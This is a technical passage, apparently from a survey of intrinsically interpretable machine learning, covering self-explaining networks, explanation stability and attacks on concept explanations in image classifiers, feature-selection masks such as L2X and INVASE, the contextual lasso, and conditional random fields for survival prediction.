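A plain sum satisfies the conditions on g, and the designer has to judge whether the concepts are readable and few. That leaves the condition on the weights for training to enforce. If the weights were constants, the chain rule would make the gradient of f equal to θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x), where the Jacobian Jₕ lists the slope of every concept with respect to every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise the departure from this:

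‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the penalty. When g is a sum, the quantity inside the bars is, by the product rule, Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x), which is the effect that the explanation leaves out. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, this quantity is 6 − 3 = 3.

When the concepts summarise a larger input, such as an image, the penalty also limits how much the prediction can change through the weights alone. If the penalty is zero everywhere, a small change to the image that leaves all the concepts unchanged must leave the prediction unchanged too. In practice λ only makes the penalty small, so such a change can still affect the prediction somewhat through the weights.

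### What an exact match rules out

Take the simplest version, with h(x) = x, a plain sum and no constant. Meeting the penalty exactly means that θ(x) = ∇f(x) at every input, and therefore that f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. Now multiply the whole input by a positive number t and follow the prediction:

d/dt f(tx) = ∇f(tx)·x = f(tx)/t

By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, the solutions are the functions that satisfy f(tx) = t × f(x) for every positive t. Doubling every feature must therefore double the prediction. The function x² fails because doubling x quadruples it. With one feature, the only solutions are straight lines through zero, possibly with a different slope on each side, as in |x|. With two features, some curved functions also qualify, such as √(x₁² + x₂²), but their graphs are still straight along every line out from zero. If the function is also differentiable at zero, it has to be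 a linear model with fixed weights.

This is an odd requirement, because the zero point of a feature is often arbitrary. For example, zero degrees is a different temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. When researchers rescale features by their mean and variance, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did for several data sets, zero is the training average.

A constant that varies with the input removes the restriction. For x² at x = 3, the weight can be 6, the contribution 18 and the constant −9. These values give the tangent line at that point. Every differentiable function has a tangent at each point, so the weights can match its slope exactly without losing accuracy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave the constant out of their formula for simplicity. The drawback of including it, for the reader, is that part of the prediction then belongs to no feature and changes from case to case. In the example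 of Hammer and colleagues, the correct local constant is 1 − x₁x₂, so it includes some of the joint effect of the two features.

The penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reached 99.11% with no penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting they tried, or about 41 more mistakes per 10,000 images. On the COMPAS data, where the task is to reproduce defendants' risk scores, the self-explaining network reached 82.02% and logistic regression 78.54%, but they give no margin of error for that gap. The penalty often improved accuracy on COMPAS and on a breast cancer data set, which they attribute to its general effect of restraining the model.

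Even so, the penalty did not become standard. Ji and colleagues note that later models in this line kept the form of self-explaining networks but moved away from the gradient constraint. Hammer and colleagues give two practical reasons to avoid it. Training has to differentiate a derivative, which takes a lot of memory and time on large tables. The slope of a deep network at a single point may also reflect a local fluctuation more than any trend a user would care about.

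### Matching a neighbourhood instead of a slope

Hammer and colleagues replaced the slope with a check on nearby points. For each training case, they create artificial neighbours by moving a random fraction of the way towards a similar case with the same label. They apply the original case's constant and weights to each neighbour and penalise the squared difference from the full network's prediction. In the x² example, the explanation at x = 3 with a weight of 3 and no constant would predict 10.5 at x = 3.5. The tangent line would predict 12, and the true value is 12.25, so the penalty is smaller for the tangent.

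The table shows the effect on the test case described earlier. The predictions in it follow from multiplying out the published weights.

| | True | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Weight on x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Weight on x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Prediction for this case | 0.604 | 0.590 | 0.601 |
| Mean squared error, all test cases | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

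The two networks are almost equally accurate, but only one has weights that a reader could use to work out what happens when x₁ changes.

Results on real data were more modest. Across seven public data sets, the penalty raised the average AUC from 0.808 to 0.818, although it lowered the AUC on two of them. Ordinary logistic regression averaged 0.820, so on these data sets the varying weights brought no overall gain in prediction that would justify the extra work of making them trustworthy.

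Hammer and colleagues also compared explanations on artificial data with a step-like target. The penalty reduced the error in the local slopes from 3.95 to 0.13, compared with 3.20 for LIME applied to an ordinary network. The penalty minimises a quantity close to this error, so a large improvement was likely. Results were mixed on measures of whether the explanation ranks the features correctly. One measure was 0.72 with the penalty, 0.76 without it and 0.86 for SHAP, a post-hoc method that averages how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to different combinations of the others.

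The TICL³ method of Eisenberg and colleagues provides some of the same protection by fitting the local weights to many similar rows at once, since weights that reproduced one prediction but missed its neighbours would fit badly. The weights describe a local trend rather than the exact slope, because the choice of rows also depends on the features.

Additive models avoid the ambiguity more directly. Ji and colleagues describe them as giving each feature its own function, which depends only on that feature's value. The contribution of x to x² is then 9, and a plot of the function shows the contribution at any other value. The basic version cannot represent a case where one feature's effect depends on another, such as chickens in town and country, unless the designer adds terms for pairs of features.

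### Learning the concepts

When an image comes without readable features, a self-explaining network has to learn its concepts during training. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want these concepts to preserve the relevant information, overlap little and have a meaning that people can recognise. To preserve information, they train h as an autoencoder: a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the concepts, and the loss includes the reconstruction error. A sparsity penalty encourages the network to describe each image with few concepts. Training does not ensure that people can recognise what a concept means, so they show the reader the training images on which each concept has its highest values, and the reader works out what those images have in common.

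In one MNIST model, a concept whose top examples were mostly sevens seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, and another for a stylised 2. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the concepts were mainly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The network misclassified one deer as a ship, and in its explanation the blue background seemed to count against "deer". This diagnosis is useful, but it depends on the reader correctly guessing what the concept means.

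### Measuring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola hold that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. They measure this by searching the neighbourhood of an input x for the point x′ that makes the following ratio largest:

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

This estimates a local Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the explanation changes as the concepts change. For post-hoc methods, which have no concepts, the raw input replaces h. A companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), shows how much explanations can change. A slight alteration to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the classifier's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but made a map of the pixels with the steepest gradients look completely different.

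In their charts, self-explaining networks were the most stable method on every data set, clearly ahead of LIME and SHAP. The search for the worst nearby point could follow gradients in the self-explaining network but had to proceed by trial for the other methods, with a limit of 40 trials for LIME. A weaker search finds less instability, so this difference favours LIME and SHAP. On the other hand, each LIME or SHAP explanation used only 100 samples. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out that LIME's random sampling can produce two different explanations for the same input. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100 samples give about seven times as much noise as 5,000. Dividing that noise by a very small distance between inputs can produce an enormous ratio. Some of LIME's measured instability may therefore be due to the settings used.

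A low ratio is also weak evidence that an explanation is right. For f(x) = x², the misleading weight θ(x) = x has a ratio of 1 and the true slope, 2x, has a ratio of 2, so the wrong explanation is more stable. The near-zero weights in the experiment by Hammer and colleagues would look even more stable if they stayed near zero elsewhere. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) observes that minimising sensitivity alone gives the same trivial explanation for every input. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three explanation methods on logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers, whose workings are known. LIME's explanations were the least stable of the three but also the most accurate.

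### An attack through the concepts

The stability condition limits how fast the weights change relative to the concepts, but not how fast the concepts change relative to the input. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, used this gap to change a network's explanations without changing its answers.

They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST, using the original code. They then took an image of one digit, such as a 9, and adjusted its pixels to bring its concept values as close as possible to those of a target image showing a different digit. A second term in the objective kept the predicted digit the same. No pixel could change by more than 0.3, which is visible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, though a person can still read the digit. In the published example, the network still classifies the altered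 image as a 9, but its concept values resemble those of a 2.

To test this at scale, Zheng and colleagues tried 100 random targets and recorded how close each attacked image's concepts could get to those of a different digit. The typical distance was smaller than that between an unaltered image and its nearest neighbour of the same digit. An attacked 9 could therefore be closer in its concepts to a 2 than an ordinary 9 is to the most similar other 9.

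The weights hardly changed during the attack, which surprised Zheng and colleagues, who had expected them to respond as if the input were a 2. This is a problem for the explanation because the prediction is just the weights times the concepts. If the weights of a 9 still give "9" when multiplied by concept values close to those of a 2, the weights may have mostly determined the prediction. The stability ratio would not reveal this problem. The attack changes the concepts a lot and the weights only a little, so the ratio between the original and the altered image is low.

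PrototypeDL, an earlier network by Oscar Li and colleagues, shows the same weakness more clearly. It classifies an image by measuring its distances to learned example images, or prototypes, and multiplying those distances by fixed weights. Because the weights never change, its stability ratio is zero, which is a perfect score. Yet in a version with 15 prototypes, an attack on an image of a handwritten 2 changed its closest prototype from a 2, at distance 0.23, to a 0, at distance 0.94, while the network still classified the image as a 2.

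Zheng and colleagues proposed fixing this by either training on attacked images or limiting how fast the concepts may change with the input. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) developed the first of these for concept bottleneck models, which learn their concepts from human labels. Their attack is meant to erase a concept the model has detected without changing the model's answer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 500 test images from each data set.

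| Training method | Digits (%) | Birds (%) | Knee X-rays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and answer together | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Concepts first, then everything | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Concepts first, then everything, with attacked images | 18 | 23 | 1 |

The attacked images account for most of the improvement, and the change in the order of training accounts for part of it. The defence teaches the model to give an attacked image the same concept labels as the original. A self-explaining network has no such labels, so the method would need a substitute, perhaps the concept values of the original image. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) still uses the three-part loss from 2018, which has no term for the stability of the concepts.

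The successors of PrototypeDL can also be manipulated. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars, and it still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. It then explained its predictions by similarity to car parts. The manipulation required full access to the model, which an outside attacker would rarely have. More generally, two patches can be close in the network's internal representation without looking alike to a person.

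Earlier studies disagreed about whether building an explanation from concepts makes the prediction more or less robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretable but Fragile?* by generating images with controlled changes and comparing a concept model with an ordinary classifier that shared the same image network. On bird images, the concept model's predictions changed more often than the classifier's at every strength of change, but only one of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a data set of ten everyday classes, both models' predictions hardly ever changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the kind of change and on the task, and that interpretability does not make a model robust.

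### Should an explanation be stable when the model is not?

Suppose that, in the model, the effect of owning chickens switches from −0.8 to +0.8 at the edge of a city. Two houses just inside and just outside the city then need opposite weights. An explanation that changed smoothly would give both houses a weight near zero and be wrong about each. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) therefore argue in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should reproduce sudden changes in the model, and that explanations should be required to be stable only when the model itself is stable.

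One example is a detector of unusual values that applies the logistic function to x². Its output probability is 0.56 at x = −0.5, falls to 0.50 at x = 0 and rises to 0.73 at x = 1. No single positive or negative weight describes the effect of x over that whole range. The slope at each point describes the effect of x close to that point, but the region where its sign holds shrinks as x approaches zero.

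Matching the slope and staying stable are therefore separate requirements, even though the gradient penalty is meant to serve both. The function |x| has a weight of −1 below zero and +1 above it. These weights equal the slope everywhere except at zero, so they incur no gradient penalty. However, the stability ratio for two points on either side of zero grows without limit as they approach each other. The match with the slope determines whether a weight is correct at a given input, while stability determines how far from that input the reader can still use it.

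Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss this problem and say the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model wants to trace an output back to everything that influenced it, including background noise in an image. Someone using the model to learn about the world wants the influences that hold up across similar cases, and may reasonably want an explanation that is more stable than the model. In the chicken example, a planner who suspects that the sharp boundary is an artefact of the training data might prefer the smoother explanation, as long as nobody presents it as a description of the model.

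Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, argue that users should control the balance among four properties: faithfulness, stability across inputs, smoothness across related features, and simplicity. All four can be optimal at once only if the model is linear. The paper cites experiments in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but reasoned better about "what if" questions with stable ones. Faithfulness and stability do not always conflict, since a noisy explanation may be both unstable and inaccurate. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, averaging explanations over nearby inputs reduces both faults.

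Yes-or-no features pose a further problem, because a slope describes the effect of a small change and a roof is either thatched or not. The COMPAS data consist largely of such features, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability there by comparing real defendants with similar records. One pair differed only in whether the record listed the person as African American, and the gradient penalty made their explanations more alike. Similar weights can still produce different scores if the weight on race is large, so an auditor would also have to compare the two predicted scores.

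## How can a model choose a few features for each input?

A list of weights is too long to read when the input has thousands of features, such as the words of a long review. Some models shorten the explanation by using only a few features to make each prediction. One network, the selector, receives the whole input and outputs a mask, a list with a one for each feature to keep and a zero for each to drop. A second network, the predictor, receives only the kept features and makes the prediction.

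### The smallest sufficient set

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, state the goal formally. For each input x, the selector should find the smallest set S of features whose values leave the distribution of the answer y unchanged:

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x)

Suppose a household has a thatched roof, four people to a room, some chickens and no radio. In an invented population, 60% of households with these four answers are poor. The figure is still 60% among all households with the first three answers, but it is 80% among all those with the first two. If no other set of three or fewer answers gives 60%, the smallest sufficient set is the roof, the crowding and the chickens.

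Exact equality is too strict for real data, where almost every feature shifts the probability a little. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Dropping the chickens then costs

0.6 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2) = 0.105

Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, but training doesn't need them. The divergence is the expected value of log p(y | x) − log p(y | x_S), and the mask affects only the last term. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising the expected log-likelihood of the correct answers given the kept features. The predictor q supplies an estimate of that likelihood, and selector and predictor train together to maximise

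E[ log q(y | masked x) − λ × (number of features kept) ]

The average runs over the training cases and over masks s drawn from the selector's distribution π(s | x). λ is the penalty for each selected feature. At λ = 0.1, dropping the question about chickens lowers the penalty by 0.1 but raises the prediction loss by 0.105, so the selector should keep it. At λ = 0.11, the selector should drop it, because the penalty is larger than the increase in loss.

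The predictor also needs a placeholder for each dropped value. Jethani and colleagues describe a special symbol that no feature can take as a value. Many designs use zero, but if a yes-or-no question is coded as 1 and 0, a dropped answer looks the same as a "no".

### One training step

Suppose that at the start of training, the selector keeps each of the four features with probability 0.5. For a poor household, it draws two masks. Mask A keeps the roof and the crowding, and the predictor gives "poor" a probability of 0.80. Mask B keeps the crowding and the chickens, and the predictor gives "poor" a probability of 0.30. With λ = 0.1, mask A has a value of log 0.80 − 0.2 = −0.42, and mask B has a value of log 0.30 − 0.2 = −1.40.

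The predictor is easy to train because its output varies smoothly with its parameters once the mask is fixed. Ordinary gradient steps therefore make "poor" more likely for both masked inputs. The selector is harder to train because its choice is discrete. Raising the probability of keeping the roof from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves the sampled mask unchanged and occasionally turns a zero into a one. The mask's derivative is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jump, so no useful gradient reaches the selector.

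Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, avoid this obstacle with a score-function estimate. They differentiate the probability of drawing a mask instead of the mask itself. If V(s) is the value of mask s and θ stands for the selector's parameters, the derivative of the expected value is

Σ V(s) × ∂π(s | x)/∂θ = E[ V(s) × ∂log π(s | x)/∂θ ]

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so a few sampled masks are enough to estimate it. When the selector chooses whether to keep each feature independently, the derivative of log π with respect to a feature's raw output is s − π, where s is that feature's entry in the mask and π is the probability of keeping it. For the roof, this derivative is +0.5 under mask A and −0.5 under mask B, so the estimate is (0.5 × −0.42 + −0.5 × −1.40)/2, or about +0.25.

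| Feature | Mask A | Mask B | Estimated gradient | With a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thatched roof | kept | dropped | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| People per sleeping room | kept | kept | −0.46 | −0.20 |
| Owns chickens | dropped | kept | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Owns a radio | dropped | dropped | +0.46 | +0.20 |

The two largest gradients are noise, because both masks keep the crowding and drop the radio, so the sample contains no comparison for either feature. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar) reduces such noise with a third network, a baseline that predicts from all the features. Training subtracts the baseline's log-likelihood, here log 0.60, from the value of every mask. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and, in this example, removes more than half of the noise.

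The step also makes the selector less likely to keep the chickens, although they belong to the smallest sufficient set, because this household is poor and chickens count as evidence against poverty. Four in ten households with the same answers are not poor, and for them mask B has the higher value. The selector therefore needs many households before the average gradient is useful. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) points out that the number of possible masks makes training harder. Four features allow 16 masks, but a sentence of twenty words allows more than a million.

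### A smooth substitute for the choice

Training can replace the discrete choice of features with a smooth approximation instead of estimating the gradient of that choice. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) does this in its method, L2X, using the Concrete distribution, also known as the Gumbel-softmax.

Suppose the selector should pick one of four features with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One way is to draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each feature, add the noise G = −log(−log u) to the logarithm of the feature's probability, and take the feature with the largest total. This picks every feature with exactly the intended probability. The Concrete distribution replaces "take the largest" with a softmax at a temperature τ:

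Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

If the random numbers are 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, a temperature of 1 gives the features shares of 0.25, 0.59, 0.07 and 0.09. At 0.1, the temperature that Chen and colleagues used, the second feature's share is 0.9998. This is almost the same as selecting that feature alone, but the shares still vary smoothly with the probabilities. Because the random numbers do not depend on the selector, ordinary gradients can pass through the sampling step.

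L2X keeps k features by drawing k such vectors and giving each feature its largest share among them. Two draws can pick the same feature, so training sometimes uses fewer than k features. Chen and colleagues note that this approach tends to have lower variance than score-function estimates. However, the predictor trains on inputs that still contain small fractions of the unwanted features, while the final explanation lists only the k features with the largest weights.

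### Rationales for text

Lei and colleagues applied the design to reviews of beer. Drinkers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate, and the model had to predict a rating from a few words of the review. Nobody told the selector which words were relevant. Since isolated words are hard to read, the penalty had two parts:

λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped words)

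These experiments set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the penalty for selecting five adjacent words in the middle of a review is 9λ₁, compared with 25λ₁ for five scattered words. One resulting rationale for a five-star appearance rating was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

About a thousand of the reviews had labels showing which aspect each sentence described. When the selector kept 14% of the words for appearance, 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance. The figures for smell and palate were 95% and 80%, with 7% of the words kept. An attention-based network that chose similar shares of the words reached 81%, 88% and 65%.

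These figures depend partly on the choice of training data. A beer rated well for one aspect is usually rated well for the others (the average correlation was 0.635). Words about smell therefore help predict the rating for appearance, and nothing in the objective discourages the selector from keeping them. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings diverged. A selector picks words that predict the rating, which may not be the words people had in mind when they gave it.

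Leaving text out can even improve a model's results. One task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Rationales with about 12% of the words gave a mean average precision of 54.6, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question. The titles that users had written gave 60.0.

### A fixed or a varying number of features

L2X keeps the same number of features for every input. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used it to explain a network that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy. They kept ten words from each review, out of an average of 231. Given only those words, the network gave the same answer as before on more than 90% of reviews. People who read the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read the whole text. However, the 84.4% figure leaves out reviews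 that the readers judged neutral, so it probably overstates how much the ten words conveyed.

A fixed number of features can't suit every input. In a standard artificial test that Ellinson and colleagues describe, the label depends on the product of features 1 and 2 when feature 11 is negative, and on features 3 to 6 otherwise. An ideal explanation therefore contains three features for some inputs and five for others. With k = 4, L2X has to include a useless feature in the first case and omit a relevant one in the second.

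INVASE decides on each feature separately and adds a penalty of λ for each one it keeps, so the number of features can vary between inputs. The user must still choose λ, which has no obvious right value. Ellinson and colleagues also say INVASE is slow to train because it uses a score-function method.

Researchers disagree about whether these two methods give built-in explanations. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) lists both among intrinsically explainable models, whereas *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) classes both as post-hoc. The same pair of networks can give either kind of explanation. The explanation is built in if the networks learn from the true labels and people use the predictor's answer, but post-hoc if they learn to imitate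 a finished model and people use that model's answer, as in the film review experiment.

### The mask as a hidden variable

Senetaire and colleagues treat the mask as a latent variable, a quantity that the data do not contain and that the model must infer. The model's prediction is then an average over all possible masks:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, s) p(s | x)

This likelihood has the same form as the integral in contextual explanation networks, but with a mask instead of a set of weights. Senetaire and colleagues show that L2X, INVASE and the rationale model all maximise a likelihood of this form, though they differ in how they optimise it.

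In the household example, if masks A and B are equally likely and no others are possible, the averaged model gives "poor" a probability of 0.55, the average of 0.80 and 0.30. The true log-likelihood is the logarithm of this average, −0.60. The objective used earlier instead averages the logarithms of 0.80 and 0.30, which gives −0.71. This objective is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood, and the two are equal when the selector puts all its probability on one mask.

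When a prediction averages over several masks, no single mask accounts for it, so Senetaire and colleagues report how likely the selector is to keep each feature. This summary can hide that some features are interchangeable. If two survey answers always agree, the selector may keep one of them at random, which gives each a score of 0.5. Those scores make the relevance of both answers look uncertain, although the prediction needs exactly one of them.

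### What a mask leaves out

A hard mask guarantees that the predictor does not receive the values of dropped features, but those values can still affect the prediction through the selector, which receives every feature. The selector can even encode the answer in its choice of features, a failure that Jethani and colleagues, Oosterhuis and colleagues, and Ellinson and colleagues have each tried to prevent. A dropped feature may also be informative but redundant, like one of the two survey answers that always agree.

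The mask does not show how the predictor combined the features it kept. A reader who sees "roof, crowding, chickens" cannot tell that the chickens lowered the probability of poverty, or by how much. Sometimes a feature's effect has no single direction. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the label depends on the product x₁x₂, so raising x₁ makes a positive label more likely when x₂ is positive and less likely when x₂ is negative. A mask can correctly include both features, but a fixed weight on x₁ would have the wrong sign for half the inputs.

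### Choosing features and their weights together

If a linear model is adequate once the context is known, the explanation can include the direction and size of each effect as well. The contextual lasso of Thompson gives such an explanation. With S(z) for the features that are active in context z and β(z) for their coefficients, its formula is

score = Σ xⱼβⱼ(z), over the features j in S(z)

The method's last layer moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and sets to zero any weight that would cross it. This operation needs no sampling and is continuous, so training can use ordinary gradients.

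The limit on the absolute weights applies to their average total over the training cases, so some contexts can have more or larger weights than others. Suppose the network first produces weights of 0.12, 0.59 and 0.64 for a city household and 1.08, 0.51 and −0.64 for a rural one, and the average total may not exceed 1.3. The layer subtracts 0.172 from the size of each weight and sets any weight smaller than that to zero. This leaves the city household with two features and a total of 0.89, and the rural household with all three and a total of 1.71. After training, the model uses the same threshold for every new case.

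Thompson's example is a model of house prices in Beijing with longitude and latitude as the context. In the inner city, where older buildings typically have no lift, the weight on having a lift is zero and a higher floor lowers the price. Further out, the weight on the floor is mostly zero. Renovation raises prices everywhere, but more in the inner city. The model predicted prices better than a deep neural network and an ordinary lasso, which uses the same sparse weights for every house.

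Because location is a separate context, changing a flat's floor or renovation status cannot change the mask or the weights. Such a change can alter the mask when a selector receives the same features it chooses among. However, keeping the context separate means the model can't represent a product such as x₁x₂ unless one of the two features belongs to the context.

### Training a network to name a sufficient subset

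*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) describes a network that predicts from the full input and has a second output that scores every feature. Features with a score of at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network makes a second prediction with different values for the features outside the explanation. The loss combines the error of the original prediction, the mismatch between the two predictions, and a penalty on the scores.

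The chosen subset provides a testable claim that these features are enough to preserve the prediction. It is not strictly a built-in explanation, because the network does not predict from the subset. Whether the claim holds depends on how the other features change. Bassan and colleagues tried three ways of changing them on images of handwritten digits. The table shows how many pixels the explanation needed and how often it preserved the prediction, first under the changes used in training and then with all other pixels set to black.

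| Other pixels during training | Pixels kept (%) | Sufficient under the same changes (%) | Sufficient on black (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst change found within a small range | 1.42 | 99.28 | 11.82 |
| Random values | 0.65 | 99.11 | 8.16 |
| Black | 23.69 | 96.52 | 96.52 |

An explanation that uses 1.42% of the image contains about 11 of its 784 pixels. Each of the other pixels could change by at most 0.12, which is little if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the rest of the digit stayed largely visible. When the rest of the image was black, those 11 pixels preserved the prediction about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The explanations that did work on a black background used nearly a quarter of the image.

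On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the trained network's explanations contained 0.46% of the pixels and were sufficient for 81% of images under small changes. Anchors, a post-hoc method that searches for sufficient subsets, reached 89% but needed 20% of the pixels. Anchors took about two minutes per image, while the trained network took roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. The training lowered the network's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points.

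On film reviews, accuracy fell by less than one point. The explanations contained 29% of the words and were sufficient for 98% of reviews when a neutral mask symbol replaced the rest. When random words replaced the rest instead, the explanations grew to half of the review.

The comparison with post-hoc methods is somewhat uneven, because those methods explained ordinary networks that had never trained on partly replaced inputs. Bassan and colleagues also found that with almost no penalty on size, the explanation for a digit stayed at 50% of the pixels, an arbitrary half left over from the random starting values. They think half the pixels probably suffice anyway. The finding suggests that the network can meet the training objective partly by learning to work with whatever subset it is given, without finding the pixels that matter most.

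None of this guarantees that a subset is the smallest possible. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest one is NP-complete even when dropped features take a single fixed value, so every known exact method needs exponential time in the worst case. Additive models, which give each feature its own function, are an exception when dropped features may vary within a small range. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that this exception no longer holds once the model includes terms for even small groups of features. They still find practical algorithms when these groups overlap little, or when the subset must pass a stricter test that lets a dropped feature take a different value in each term. For example, an explanation that leaves out chicken ownership would have to hold even if the household counted as owning chickens in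 one term and not in another.

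## How can a graphical model serve as the explanation?

A set of weights or a mask explains one answer, such as whether a household is poor. But some predictions consist of several answers that constrain one another. For example, a model can estimate how long a patient will live by dividing the coming months into intervals and predicting whether the patient will have died by the end of each one. If the answer is yes for one interval, it must be yes for every later one.

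Separate linear models ignore this constraint. Suppose three logistic regressions, one per interval, give a patient scores of −1, 0 and 1. The probabilities of death by the end of each interval are then 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, which rise over time as they should. But if the three predictions are independent, 27% of the probability belongs to impossible sequences, such as death in the first interval and life in the second. With scores of 0, 1 and −1, the forecast would be impossible, because the probability of having died would drop from 0.73 to 0.27. Al-Shedivat and colleagues point out that LIME, a post-hoc method, can readily explain a single output but is not straightforward to extend to linked outputs.

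### A conditional random field with three intervals

A conditional random field (CRF) assigns a probability to each whole sequence of outputs. Its graph shows which outputs depend directly on one another, and each linked group of outputs, a, contributes a factor:

P(y | x, θ) = (1/Z) × Πₐ exp(θₐ · fₐ(x, y))

fₐ is a list of quantities computed from the features and the outputs in the group, and θₐ contains their weights. Z is the sum of the same product over all possible sequences, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

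Chun-Nam Yu and colleagues applied this form to survival in 2011. Let yₜ be 1 if the patient has died by the end of interval t, and 0 otherwise. Each interval has its own weights θₜ, which give it a score sₜ = x · θₜ. A sequence's total is the sum of sₜ over the intervals where yₜ is 1. A pairwise term for neighbouring intervals gives zero probability to any sequence in which a 0 follows a 1. With three intervals, only four sequences remain. The table uses the scores −1, 0 and 1 again, with no other pairwise effect.

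| Sequence | Meaning | Total | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Survives all three intervals | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 001 | Dies in the third | 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 011 | Dies in the second | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 111 | Dies in the first | −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The patient's chance of being alive is 0.87 after the first interval, 0.50 after the second and 0.13 after the third. In this model, this chance can never rise from one interval to the next. Deleting the impossible sequences from the three separate regressions and rescaling the rest would give the same four probabilities.

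The pairwise term also has learned values for the permitted pairs 00, 01 and 11. These values shift the log-odds between neighbouring sequences by the same amount for every patient, so a constant in each interval's score could have the same effect.

In general, m intervals allow m + 1 sequences. For three years divided into 156 weeks, a computer therefore finds Z by adding 157 terms. Without constraints, 156 yes-or-no answers would have more than 10⁴⁶ combinations. Other graphs may need special algorithms or approximations.

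### New weights for each patient and interval

In the model of Yu and colleagues, the weights differ between intervals but are the same for all patients. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *Personalized Survival Prediction with Contextual Explanation Networks*, generate them for each patient with a recurrent network, which works through a sequence step by step and carries a state h from one step to the next:

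hₜ = RNN(hₜ₋₁, c)

θₜ = α₁(hₜ) D₁ + … + α_K(hₜ) D_K

All patients and intervals share the same dictionary of atoms, D₁ to D_K, so only the attention α changes between them. Suppose a dictionary has one atom for acute illness and one for chronic illness. The acute atom has a constant of −3, a weight of +2 on being on a ventilator and no weight on cancer. The chronic atom has a constant of −1, no weight on being on a ventilator and a weight of +2 on cancer. For a patient with both conditions, moving the attention from the acute atom to the chronic atom produces the scores from the example above.

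| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the chronic atom | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Constant | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Weight on ventilator | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Weight on cancer | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Raising one interval's score by 1, with the others unchanged, multiplies the odds of death by the end of that interval by e, or about 2.7. But a feature usually has a weight in several intervals, and these effects combine. If the same patient did not have cancer and the attention stayed the same, all three scores would be −1, and the probability of death by the end of the second interval would fall from 0.50 to 0.12. Someone who looked only at the second interval's weight of +1 would expect 0.27. The reader has to consider the weights for all intervals together, which is harder than reading a single sum.

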